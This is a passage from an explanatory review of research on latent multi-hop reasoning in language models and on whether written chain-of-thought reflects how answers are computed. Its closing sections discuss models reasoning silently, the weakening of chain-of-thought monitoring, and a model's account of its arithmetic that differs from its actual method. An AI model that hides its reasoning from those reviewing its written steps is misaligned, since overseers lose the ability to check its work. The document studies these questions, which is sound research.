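These doubts matter less for two-hop questions than for the comparison with the brain. To answer the spider question in steps, a model only needs to make "spider" available to whatever looks up the number of legs. It doesn't need to use the same system for arithmetic or poetry. The ablation results can't show whether the model has one shared workspace or separate routes, because removing the ten strongest directions would disrupt either one.

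### Would next-word training produce these directions anyway?

The newsletter essay *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, from axrlab, describes the J-space as a small number of directions that make the model better at its core function, prediction. A sceptic could argue that the J-space is nothing more than this, since a network trained to predict words will naturally develop directions that make particular words more likely, and a method that searches for such directions will find them.

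Gurnee and colleagues agree about the origin. They found the J-space in a model that had only learned to predict text, before any training as an assistant. Nanda, who is persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, suggests how learning to predict text could produce such a space. Many parts of the network need to use the same direction for "basketball", but almost any direction would work. If training often nudges them slightly towards the direction that produces the word, those nudges add up over many examples, while nudges in other directions cancel out.

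This explains why the model would store concepts in a form related to words, but not how it uses them. A direction that only made the word "French" more likely wouldn't lead the model to answer "Victor Hugo". Removing the J-space also harms ordinary text prediction much less than it harms answers to two-hop questions. If the J-space served only to choose the next word, text prediction should suffer at least as much. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the ablation deliberately spares likely next words.

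If the form of the J-space depends on what a model can produce, it might differ in a model that produces more than text. Gurnee and colleagues predict that language models that can generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. A J-lens built only from words could then miss some intermediate concepts.

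## How do models learn to combine facts internally?

A network can represent a concept clearly and still be unable to use it for the next step. Suppose it has learned from separate sentences that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. It can answer a direct question about either fact. But for it to give the birth year of Barack's wife without writing out intermediate steps, the second fact must be stored in a later layer than the one where it identifies Michelle.

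The name "Michelle" appears in the sentence about her birth, so the network can look up 1964 in its lower layers. Predicting that sentence doesn't require another copy of the fact in the higher layers, where the second hop would need it. Whether the network learns a copy it can use there depends on the rest of its training data.

### Training far past memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities and trained an eight-layer network on all the facts. They also trained it on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, along with the answers. They used about seven questions for each fact, but built them from only 95% of the facts, so the other 2,000 facts appeared in training only on their own.

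After about 14,000 training steps, the network had memorised its training data, but its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these combinations approached 100%, a kind of late improvement called grokking. Accuracy on combinations of the unpractised facts did not improve even after two million steps.

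Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and replaced activations with those from other questions to see what had changed. In the fully trained network, the lower five layers find the intermediate concept, and the upper three combine it with the second relation to look up the answer. The intermediate concept was already readable when the network had only memorised its training data, but at that point the answer hardly depended on it. The dependence grew during the long second phase, so the network seems to have learned the second hop much later than the first.

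Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the network has to store. With 7.2 two-hop questions for each of the 38,000 practised facts, there are about 274,000 two-hop answers:

memorising everything: 40,000 + 274,000 = 314,000 entries

taking the steps in order: at most 2 × 40,000 = 80,000 entries

The second figure counts every fact twice, because the network needs one copy in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the solution that needs less storage. If this explanation is right, the network should learn faster when it gets more two-hop questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, it reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished memorising. Adding more facts at the same ratio did not speed up learning in this way.

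The explanation also accounts for the failure on unpractised facts. No training question uses them for a second hop, so copying them into the upper layers would not help the network answer those questions. The network's success on a different task, comparing two entities by attributes such as age, supports this explanation. It could compare them even with unpractised facts because it can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, without a second copy.

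Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that with enough training, their network could use an unpractised fact for the first hop if a practised one followed, but could never use one for the second. They also removed some practised facts from only the second hop of the training questions. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts for the second hop, while its other answers were unaffected.

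In their experiments, the logit lens already recovered the intermediate concept in 92.1% of cases for practised facts while the network could still do little more than repeat memorised answers. This is another reason not to treat a readable concept as proof that a model can combine facts.

### Is it enough to store the fact in the right place?

One possible remedy is for the upper layers to reuse the lower layers' weights, so that a fact stored once is available at both depths. Wang and colleagues found that such a design did better on unpractised facts. But He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found that it doesn't fully solve the problem. They taught 2,000 new facts to networks with shared weights that had already learned to combine facts. The networks could use a new fact for the first hop almost immediately. When the second hop required a new fact, they reached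 the right intermediate concept but not the answer.

The network may represent Michelle in one way when her name is the answer to a question, as in the first hop, and in another when the question is about her, as in the second. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* tests this by inserting the activation that the first hop produces into a one-hop question, in place of the name. The network could not get from this activation to the answer for combinations of facts it had not practised.

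This is why *Feature Resemblance* (2026) adds "zero-hop" examples, in which the same name is both input and output. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, two-hop reasoning is impossible without them. In larger experiments, the examples helped less as the task became more complex. Networks modelled on Llama, Qwen and Gemma were almost perfect when the first hop had one possible relation, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number rose to nine.

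In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) got a standard eight-layer network to combine facts it had not practised combining by changing only its training data. They presented every fact a second time with a placeholder token, which moved the fact to the position where the second hop takes place in a two-hop question. The network then learned to answer questions that required the unpractised combinations, with no extra two-hop examples. Without the change, its accuracy on these questions stayed near zero.

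The method failed when only the unpractised facts appeared in the new format, and when the researchers removed all the two-hop questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the new format to what the network has learned about combining facts. Their main experiments used 200 entities and 20 relations, which is small but enough to show that the failure isn't a fixed limit of the standard architecture.

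High accuracy doesn't prove that the network takes the steps in order. He and colleagues produced what they call fake grokking by adding training questions that used the unpractised facts only for the second hop. Accuracy rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the network did not reach its answers through a readable intermediate concept. It also later failed to combine new facts with old ones.

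### Teaching invented facts to larger models

These networks are tiny and are trained only on artificial data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, used pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned the models on these facts, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, which asks for the birth city of the person's spouse, answered both with and without written steps. They tested the models on the same question for the other 243 pairs.

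All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers also measured the probability given to the right city, which can show a slight preference that accuracy misses. It was about the same as for a city taken from another question.

The results depended on where the models had met the two facts:

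| Source of the two facts | Llama 3 8B's accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second learned in pretraining | About 20% |

The same-document result is weak evidence of latent reasoning because, as Balesni and colleagues suggest, the model can learn to associate "Russ" and "Showing" directly if they appear in the same document. Accuracy fell back to chance when facts about ten other couples separated the two sentences, although the model still gave the right answer slightly more probability than chance.

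They also tried two ways to make the models take the steps. The first forced the models to store the two facts in layers that matched the order of the hops. This barely helped, which is further evidence that storing facts at the right depth isn't sufficient. The second rewarded the model for representing the spouse in its middle layers, but the model learned to do this only for the training questions.

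### How the conclusions changed

The first version of the paper called the failure a "curse" and said it might be a fundamental limitation of language models. It also reported that models scored zero on more than half of the categories of real two-hop questions when they couldn't write out their reasoning. The paper suggested that models succeeded on the others because the two facts had appeared together in pretraining.

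The current version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, adds the experiment in the last row of the table and draws a different conclusion. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts about made-up people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that combined these facts with ones the model had learned in pretraining, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without written steps.

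The model knew the invented facts almost perfectly but only about 65% of the real ones. It would have scored around 65% if it had combined everything it knew, but it scored a little under a third of that. The paper says that no shortcut could explain the result. That may be too strong for the set about birth countries, since one example is that Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. Surnames give no such hint in the set about programming languages.

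Balesni and colleagues now say that models can combine separately learned facts if they learned one of them in pretraining. They also warn that models may fail artificial tests despite having this ability, and may answer real questions correctly through memorisation.

### Why might invented facts behave differently?

The researchers were surprised that a model could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. Results from small networks suggest a possible reason. Ye and colleagues and He and colleagues found that a network could use an unpractised or new fact for the first hop but not for the second. In the successful experiment, the invented fact always came first and the real one second. A good test would be to teach a model an invented fact for the second hop, after a real one, because the model should fail if this explanation is right.

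Models get far more training on real things in pretraining than on invented ones in fine-tuning. Texts mention Finland both as the answer to where someone was born and as the subject of sentences about its capital or language. Training on many such texts encourages the model to represent Finland in a form that works for both. In the fine-tuning data, the invented person Hay appears in one fact as a spouse, in another as someone with a birthplace, and in at most one two-hop question, though in many wordings.

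Balesni and colleagues also gave their models far less practice than the small networks had, with 0.5 two-hop questions per fact compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. They acknowledge that this may have given the models too little reason to learn the steps.

A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question, and this happens with invented facts as well as facts from pretraining. Models may therefore store both kinds in a similar way, but the two could still differ in how easily a model can use them for a second hop of reasoning.

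### How much practice do longer chains need?

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how the amount of practice grows with the number of hops. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, such as that Jennifer's instructor is Robert. Each person could be the starting point for 20 relations. A question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" started from one of 100 people, so the number of possible questions with k hops was

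100 × 20ᵏ

The training data included every individual fact and a random sample of the questions. The table gives the smallest sample tested that brought accuracy on new questions above 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

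Each extra hop required ten times as many questions, although they made up a smaller share of all possible questions. The network's accuracy on four-hop questions jumped from 6.3% with a million questions to 100% with two million. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the researchers tried only a few sample sizes, and only one for two-hop questions.

The cause seems to be the number of possible combinations of relations, more than the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples.

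The order of training also mattered. A network that started with two-hop questions and moved on to longer ones needed 100,000 four-hop questions, a twentieth of the original number. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only a little. Yao and colleagues found that the gradual approach let the network learn the early lookups first and then build the later ones on them.

The successful four-hop network found the intermediate people in order, from lower layers to higher ones. Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops in the worst case, if attention doesn't depend on which person the question starts from:

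L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here, L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits in each stored number, d the length of the activation vector and H the number of attention heads. For a network with 12 heads, 16-bit numbers and vectors of length 768, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require a second layer until a chain has more than a million hops. It describes how depth has to grow in theory, but it doesn't explain why real models struggle with three or four hops.

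### Putting documents together

Developers usually join several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. This could let a model connect facts from separate documents. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, using three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on Wikipedia articles from two question-answering benchmarks, either separately or in groups, and then trained them to answer the benchmarks' questions from memory.

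Grouping articles during training improved accuracy up to a point. Gemma 2 2B answered 58.6% of the HotpotQA questions correctly after training on the articles separately, 64.6% with groups of four, and 57.7% with groups of ten. The gain nearly disappeared when tokens could attend only to their own article, and disappeared completely when the same articles stayed together in the same order throughout training. Models therefore seem to benefit from training on an article alongside a changing set of others.

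These results are weaker evidence of latent reasoning than the paper's title suggests, because the models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering. The intermediate fact was therefore often already in the text. Prato and colleagues call the task latent because the model has to recall the articles instead of receiving them in the prompt. Each group also came from the articles listed for a single question, so the two articles needed for an answer could appear side by side, which would rarely happen with random grouping in ordinary pretraining.

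### Moving the written steps inside the model

Another approach starts with reasoning that works in writing and trains the model to do it without words. A latent chain-of-thought model runs several times before it answers, passing vectors from one run to the next instead of writing words. It still has to compute intermediate results internally, but it can take more steps than a single forward pass allows.

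CODI trains one network in two roles. As the teacher, it writes out each step and then the answer. As the student, it produces a fixed number of vectors in place of the written steps, and then the answer. The student is trained to answer correctly and to match the teacher's activation just before the answer.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined small CODI models with three layers and, by default, six latent vectors. Their task was a chain of sums in which the model multiplies the current result by the next number, adds 1, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 50. For the numbers 3, 4 and 5:

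3 × 4 + 1 = 13

13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16

On two-hop problems like this one, the intermediate result (13) was readable at all six latent vectors. To find out where the model used it, Liang and Pan changed one of the earlier numbers and then restored activations from the original run. Restoring activations at the position just before the latent vectors could repair every answer. Restoring the first vector repaired about 80%, and restoring the second repaired about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring any of the last four repaired none, even though the result was readable there. The last number in the problem reached the answer position directly by a separate route.

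On three-hop problems, the model formed both intermediate results. With four or more hops, usually only the last one or two were readable. Giving the model up to 20 latent vectors didn't reliably produce a more complete chain of intermediate results.

The model can sometimes answer correctly with this partial computation because the task discards information. If a step multiplies by 25 and the divisor is 50, every even number leaves a remainder of 0 and every odd number leaves 25, so all that matters from the earlier steps is whether their result was odd or even. When the divisor is prime, no step merges different results in this way, so the answer still depends on the whole chain.

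Accuracy fits this explanation fairly well:

| Divisor | Written steps | CODI | No chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 46 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 48 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

The result for 46 looks more like a gradual change than the sharp split Liang and Pan describe between prime and other divisors. With 46, about half of the possible multipliers keep all results distinct, and nearly all the others merge them only in pairs, so the model can discard much less than with 48.

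A model trained on written steps may not carry out the same steps internally. CODI followed the full chain on short problems. On longer ones, it computed only the last steps, and it mostly failed when the answer depended on the whole chain. The model still computes those last steps, so it isn't just recalling a memorised link between question and answer, but it skips or compresses much of the teacher's written reasoning.

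### Which findings apply to large pretrained models?

The difficulty with the second hop is the finding most likely to carry over to pretrained models. It would explain why back-patching repaired many wrong answers in the ones Biran and colleagues studied. The importance of practice probably carries over too, since it fits the large difference between countries and years in SOCRATES, though nobody has shown that practice causes that difference.

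Models can combine natural facts, despite the complete failure on separately learned facts. The best models tested on SOCRATES could already combine many facts without the known shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues attribute this ability to pretraining. In Greenblatt's tests on natural facts, later models could manage three hops.

The tenfold increase in training data for each hop is also unlikely to hold for these models. Yao and colleagues used random facts, so knowing one person's instructor didn't help in guessing another's. Real facts have patterns that a model can reuse, and ordinary text contains short chains of facts that could help it learn longer ones. Even the largest networks they tried needed the extra data, but those had only 770 million parameters. The CODI results are even harder to extend because they come from three-layer networks doing one kind of arithmetic.

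For facts that developers add after pretraining, the experiments with invented facts are a better guide. A model that has just learned a country's new capital may name it when asked directly but fail to use it when the question mentions only a landmark in that country. If the model stores separate copies of the old fact for the first and second hops, as the network in Wang and colleagues' experiment did, it might answer with the old capital.

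## Does the written reasoning show where the answer was worked out?

A model that writes out its reasoning can still get its answer some other way. Suppose someone asks the spider question and adds "think step by step". By the end of the question, the network may already have computed "8". It then writes that the animal is a spider, that spiders have eight legs, and that the answer is 8. The steps are correct, but the model would have given the same answer without writing them.

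Alternatively, the network may not have an answer by the end of the question. In that case, it has to write "spider" before it can look up the number of legs, so the written steps are part of how it works out the answer.

The text could be identical in both cases, so reading it isn't enough to tell them apart. One test is to change "spider" to "ant" in the written step and let the model continue. If the answer becomes "6", the model was using the written word. If it stays "8", the model probably has another route from the question, although it might have noticed the mistake and corrected it. A model can also use both routes at once, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku used two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin".

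### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a method clearly different from the one it described. Their attribution graph shows two main paths working in parallel. One combines the rough sizes of the two numbers and puts the sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and is effectively a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

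Neither path gives the answer by itself. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together favour 95. The rough path can be off by as much as 4 without causing an error, because the last digit corrects it.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, while its method of adding developed because it produced correct predictions.

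The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to it. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, later forward passes could have used those words. The example therefore shows that a model's account of its method can be wrong, but not that steps written before an answer have no effect on it.

### Looking for the answer before the first step

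Researchers can test whether a model has an answer before it writes any reasoning by looking for that answer in its activations while it reads the question. Activations at the question's tokens can't depend on reasoning the model writes later, so an answer readable there must come from the question alone. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) ran this test on Gemma-3-4B-it, the small open model with 34 layers, using both the logit lens and the J-lens.

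One prompt from Zahedi and colleagues says that the Sydney Opera House is in a country, asks for that country's capital, and tells the model to think step by step. At the question mark, before the model had written "Australia", the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 onwards, and the logit lens did so from layer 27. They chose a landmark outside the capital so that the lens couldn't just be detecting the landmark's own city.

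They then tested 400 questions, 100 of each of four types. Retrieval questions need one fact, such as a country's capital. The answer to a multi-hop question is a fact about the country where a celebrity was born. Serial questions require several deductions, or keeping track of a situation as it changes. In ordering questions, the model must arrange several objects using clues.

The results cover only the 258 questions the model answered correctly. An answer counted as readable early if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the written reasoning began. Because this test checks hundreds of places, a lens might rank the right answer first by chance, so Zahedi and colleagues also searched for a plausible wrong answer to each question, such as Lisbon when the answer was Madrid.

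| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable early with the logit lens | Readable early with the J-lens | Wrong answer readable early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 80 | 89% | 92% | At most 5% |
| Multi-hop | 44 | 39% | 43% | At most 5% |
| Serial | 73 | 53% | 63% | At most 5% |
| Ordering | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

For the first three types, the right answer appeared far more often than the wrong one, so the lenses detected more than the kind of word the question called for. In ordering puzzles, the right answer didn't stand out, even though the lenses evidently detected the names of the objects. The wrong answers had an advantage in these puzzles, because when there were several, the researchers counted whichever one ranked highest. Still, since the lenses could detect the names, the model seems to solve these puzzles while it writes.

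An early answer may still play no part in what the model writes, and Zahedi and colleagues did not change any activations in this experiment to test this. In their experiment with cities and capitals, described earlier, swapping the state at a US city's name produced the new state's capital in 92% of pairs. The same swap at the last token did so in at most 8%, even though the state was also readable there.

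One proposed test is to swap the early answer and see whether the written steps and the conclusion change. Suppose researchers replaced "Canberra" with "Wellington" in the activations at the question mark. If the model still wrote "Australia" but concluded with "Wellington", the answer would have come from those activations. If it also changed "Australia" to "New Zealand", the early answer would have shaped the steps. If nothing changed, the model might have worked out the answer in the written steps, or the swap might have missed the directions that the model uses.

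An early answer also doesn't show how the model found it. The model could get "Canberra" from Australia or from a memorised link with the Opera House. For similar questions about cities outside the United States, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, which suggests a shortcut. But swapping the country encoded at the city's name changed the answer as intended in 98% of pairs, so the model could use the country.

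### Cutting the written reasoning short

Another approach is to interrupt a model partway through its reasoning and ask for the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to compare 11 languages. Its main tests used three open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The easier problems were 250 school mathematics questions, and the harder ones came from the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary school students.

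Each model wrote a complete solution in the language of the question. The researchers then kept only part of it, such as the first 10% or 20% of its sentences, and made the model answer immediately. If the answer was right, they checked whether it already appeared in the part they had kept, because then the model could have copied it.

Their latent reasoning score combines the two measurements at each cut and averages the result over all the cuts:

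accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers already in the text)

Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right when its reasoning is cut off after the first 30%, and the text up to that point already contains the answer in a third of those correct cases. The value at that cut is 0.6 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.4.

The largest model's score on school mathematics was 0.53 in English and between 0.44 and 0.52 in eight other languages, but only 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. Scores rose with model size in every language. Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that in languages with little training text, latent reasoning is weaker and models rely more on fully written steps.

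The second part of that conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. A model gets a low score if it rarely finds the right answer at all, whatever it does with its written steps. Dividing the score by the average accuracy removes this effect and gives the share of correct answers that came before the answer appeared in the text:

| Problems given to the largest model | Average accuracy over all cuts | Latent reasoning score | Score divided by accuracy |
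|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| School mathematics, Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| AIME, English | 0.18 | 0.06 | 33% |

The model solved far fewer problems in Swahili than in English, but when it did solve one, it was at least as likely to do so before writing the answer. Difficulty did matter. On the AIME problems, the model reached about two-thirds of its correct answers only after the answer was already in the text.

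A model can score high without having known the answer from the start, because a partial solution might contain every step except the last multiplication, leaving very little to work out silently. The results with no written reasoning avoid this problem. In those results, first-attempt accuracy on school mathematics was around 20% in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

Some of those answers may have come from memory, since the school problems are well known. To check, the researchers took the questions that a model could answer without written steps and changed one number in each to make the old answer wrong. In English, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of them in at least one of ten attempts. This figure slightly overstates memorisation, because about 10% of the edits accidentally left the answer the same. When the researchers reworded the questions instead,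 the model found the right answer to 81% of them.

These results rule out pure recall of the exact wording, but they are weaker evidence of calculation than they seem. For the changed numbers, the researchers report only how often the model repeated the old answer, not how often it gave the correct new one, so a model that guessed at random would also do well.

They also used the logit lens to track how the right answer became more prominent across the layers. The pattern was very similar in all 11 languages, and activations for languages with plenty of training text most closely resembled those for English. They take this as a sign that the languages share a process centred on English. This evidence is only a resemblance, whereas the earlier experiment intervened directly by swapping English words, which changed Claude's Chinese answer.

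Training can also change where the answer appears in the text. Nemotron-32B, which the paper describes as trained with reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), averaged 0.88 accuracy on the English school problems but had a latent reasoning score of only 0.11. It often wrote the right answer within the first fifth of its steps and then kept reasoning, possibly checking the answer.

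### Newer models can do more without writing

Researchers got these results with fairly small models, and the largest ones can now solve much harder problems without writing out their working. The UK AI Security Institute tested this ability as part of its work for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve problems that would take those students about 6 minutes at most. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and the 40-minute figure is somewhat higher than the institute's figure in Astra's system card.

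Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of the tasks models can do without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year, so Astra seems to be well ahead of the trend.

The OpenAI paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some changes to the architecture also help. A base model has been through pretraining only, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

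If models get better at silent reasoning as they get better at predicting text, developers will improve silent reasoning even without aiming to. That would weaken one reason for trusting written steps. If a model can't solve a problem without writing, it must do at least part of the computation in its text. This argument no longer applies once the model can solve the problem silently, so researchers have to test whether the written steps affect the answer.

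But a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still rely on written reasoning when it can use it. The institute's mathematics test and OpenAI's finding about perplexity concern what models can do without written reasoning, so they don't measure how often a model's written reasoning has no effect on its answer.

### What written steps still have to do

Many hard problems still require written reasoning because they need more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. The ordering puzzles and the AIME problems fit this explanation, as does the finding that ablating the J-space harmed Claude's mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps. On problems well beyond the 40-minute level, even Astra probably has to write out its reasoning most of the time.

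The harder a problem is for a particular model, the more reason there is to think that the model used its written steps to work out the answer. The same text can therefore be stronger evidence of this for one model than for another. On a 20-minute competition problem, the models that reached only 6 minutes without written reasoning very likely worked out the answer in the written steps, but Astra might not have needed them.

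Even when the written steps are necessary for the answer, they don't show all of the reasoning. Suppose a model adding up a budget writes "36 + 59 = 95" and then uses 95 in the next line. If changing 95 to 85 changes the final total, that line is part of the computation. But it doesn't show that the model got 95 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. Each written result comes from at least one forward pass, and the text can leave out whatever the network works out within that pass.

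How much of the computation is missing from the written reasoning depends on how much a model can do between one written result and the next. When working out a yearly budget, a weaker model might have to write down the subtotal for every month, while a stronger one might write only the total for the year. Both models could be using their written results in later steps, but someone checking the stronger model's text would have no monthly subtotals in which to find a mistake.
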